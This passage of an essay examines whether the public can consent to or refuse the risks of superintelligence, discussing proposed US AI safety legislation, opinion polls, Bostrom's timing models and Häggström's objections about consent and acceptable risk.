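The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting people leave the exposure because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. A rule covering only public releases would not address a model that escaped during testing. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reports that the government could also use emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and that states could adopt stronger protections. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months, which they consider far too long.

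These bills would give a veto to officials rather than the public. A regulator could approve a model that most people opposed, just as an American ethics committee can approve an emergency trial over a community's objections. Voters would have to influence the regulator through elections. That control is weak, but it is stronger than anything an individual can do alone, and it is probably the only kind that could work for people who want no superintelligence at all.

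Surveys suggest that many Americans would opt out of catastrophic AI risk if they could. In a poll released with the superintelligence statement and quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the existing course of fast, unregulated development. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters favoured requiring companies to be able to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Hashim and colleagues mention a late-2026 poll, commissioned by their publication Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

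Governments need not treat these polls as a binding refusal. Saying no in a survey takes no effort, and an off switch is especially easy to favour because voters give up nothing until somebody uses it. People might answer differently if the question mentioned delayed cures or foreign competition. But the public's silence cannot count as consent to the race for superintelligence, because people say no when pollsters ask them and have no effective way to object.

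According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Without such tools, a slowdown might not happen even if a majority voted for it.

### Whom a national decision leaves out

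About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If the US government approves a dangerous model, it also exposes the other 96% to the risk, and they have no vote there. Children in the United States and future generations everywhere have no vote either, though many of those children would lose more years of life than the adults deciding for them.

The vote on mosquitoes in the Florida Keys raised the same difficulty for a single neighbourhood, but AI could affect the whole planet. A national decision to stop is somewhat easier to justify to foreigners than a decision to go ahead, because stopping does not put their lives at risk from a new technology. Stopping could still deprive them of medicines they badly want.

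One country's refusal may also fail to end the exposure, because companies elsewhere could build the same system. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see it in existing systems. Ord's view may be too optimistic if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. If he is right, an agreement could also protect the nearly four in five people who live outside those two countries, but their safety would depend on governments they did not choose.

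### People who die while the world waits

The most serious objection to collective refusal is that waiting kills people too. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He thinks building one is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. Cancer patients who would die during a pause have not consented to it and cannot opt out of it, just as healthy people cannot opt out of the launch of a superintelligence.

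His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

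(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33%.

Few people would take a 97% chance of death in exchange for a 3% chance of living for centuries. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models allow for this kind of caution, for people caring less about the distant future, and for safety research reducing the risk over time. In these models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology fairly quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

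These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume a constant death rate, so an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies each year. With eight billion people, that is 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year. The constant rate makes the next year or two look about three times as deadly as they are, though it matters less over several decades, as today's young people grow old.

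A simpler calculation uses the actual number of deaths each year. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is about the most favourable assumption for moving fast. A year's delay would then mean at most 62 million more deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If a year of safety research cut the chance of killing everyone from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these assumptions the delay is narrowly worthwhile, but it would not be if the research cut the risk by only half a percentage point.

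The calculation also leaves out people who do not yet exist, as does Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered. He also writes in the paper that its models do not imply particular policies. Häggström finds this unsatisfactory because policymakers may take the numbers literally, and he objects that most people also care about what happens after they die.

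Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on the question of who decides. A heart patient weighs the risks and chooses for himself, whereas an AI company would be choosing for everyone, including people who never asked for the operation. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since those who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from faster AI development than those who are young and comfortable. An average across all of them cannot show that any particular person has agreed. Häggström complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent".

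One answer to the objection about delay is that killing people is morally different from failing to save them. No AI company gave cancer to the people who die of it during a pause. This answer is persuasive when researchers decide not to build something, but less so for a legal ban, because a government that stops others from developing a cure is doing more than failing to save people. People who are dying can reasonably object to a ban that lasts longer than safety requires.

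Their complaint is a reason to give them a say, not to let companies decide for everybody. In a fair vote on whether to wait, a cancer patient would count as much as a healthy teenager. Unlike extinction, a decision to wait can also be reversed by a later vote, although not for people who have died by then.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. Governments might enforce it with oppressive surveillance, or exempt the military. Research could move to secret projects or to less careful countries. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI progress could be dangerously sudden once the pause ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but not to reject the power to stop, because Bostrom's own preferred plan also requires somebody to hold back a finished system that its owners would like to use.

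### Risks that people impose on each other every day

Another reply is that everyone imposes risks on others without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses. If people needed consent from everyone they might harm, ordinary activities such as driving and flying would be impossible.

Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. Crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, but nobody thinks pedestrians need public approval to cross. He would not object to a new AI model if its chance of ending civilisation were equally negligible.

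It is hard to decide how small a risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which would be a great many for a single product. Häggström does not treat that calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. But his and Amodei's estimates are at least 100,000 times higher than one in a million.

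Ordinary risks are also easier to accept for reasons other than their size. Most people who face danger from traffic also benefit from roads, and many of them drive. Governments license drivers and require insurance. If people die at a junction, others can install traffic lights there. All this gives people some protection and some influence over the risks they share, though it doesn't amount to individual consent.

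Advanced AI could become more like traffic in these respects if governments tested models, made developers pay for harm, and stopped releases that looked too dangerous. The comparison would still fail for extinction, because nobody would be left to improve the rules after the first accident. Häggström therefore thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and argues that their current tests cannot show this.
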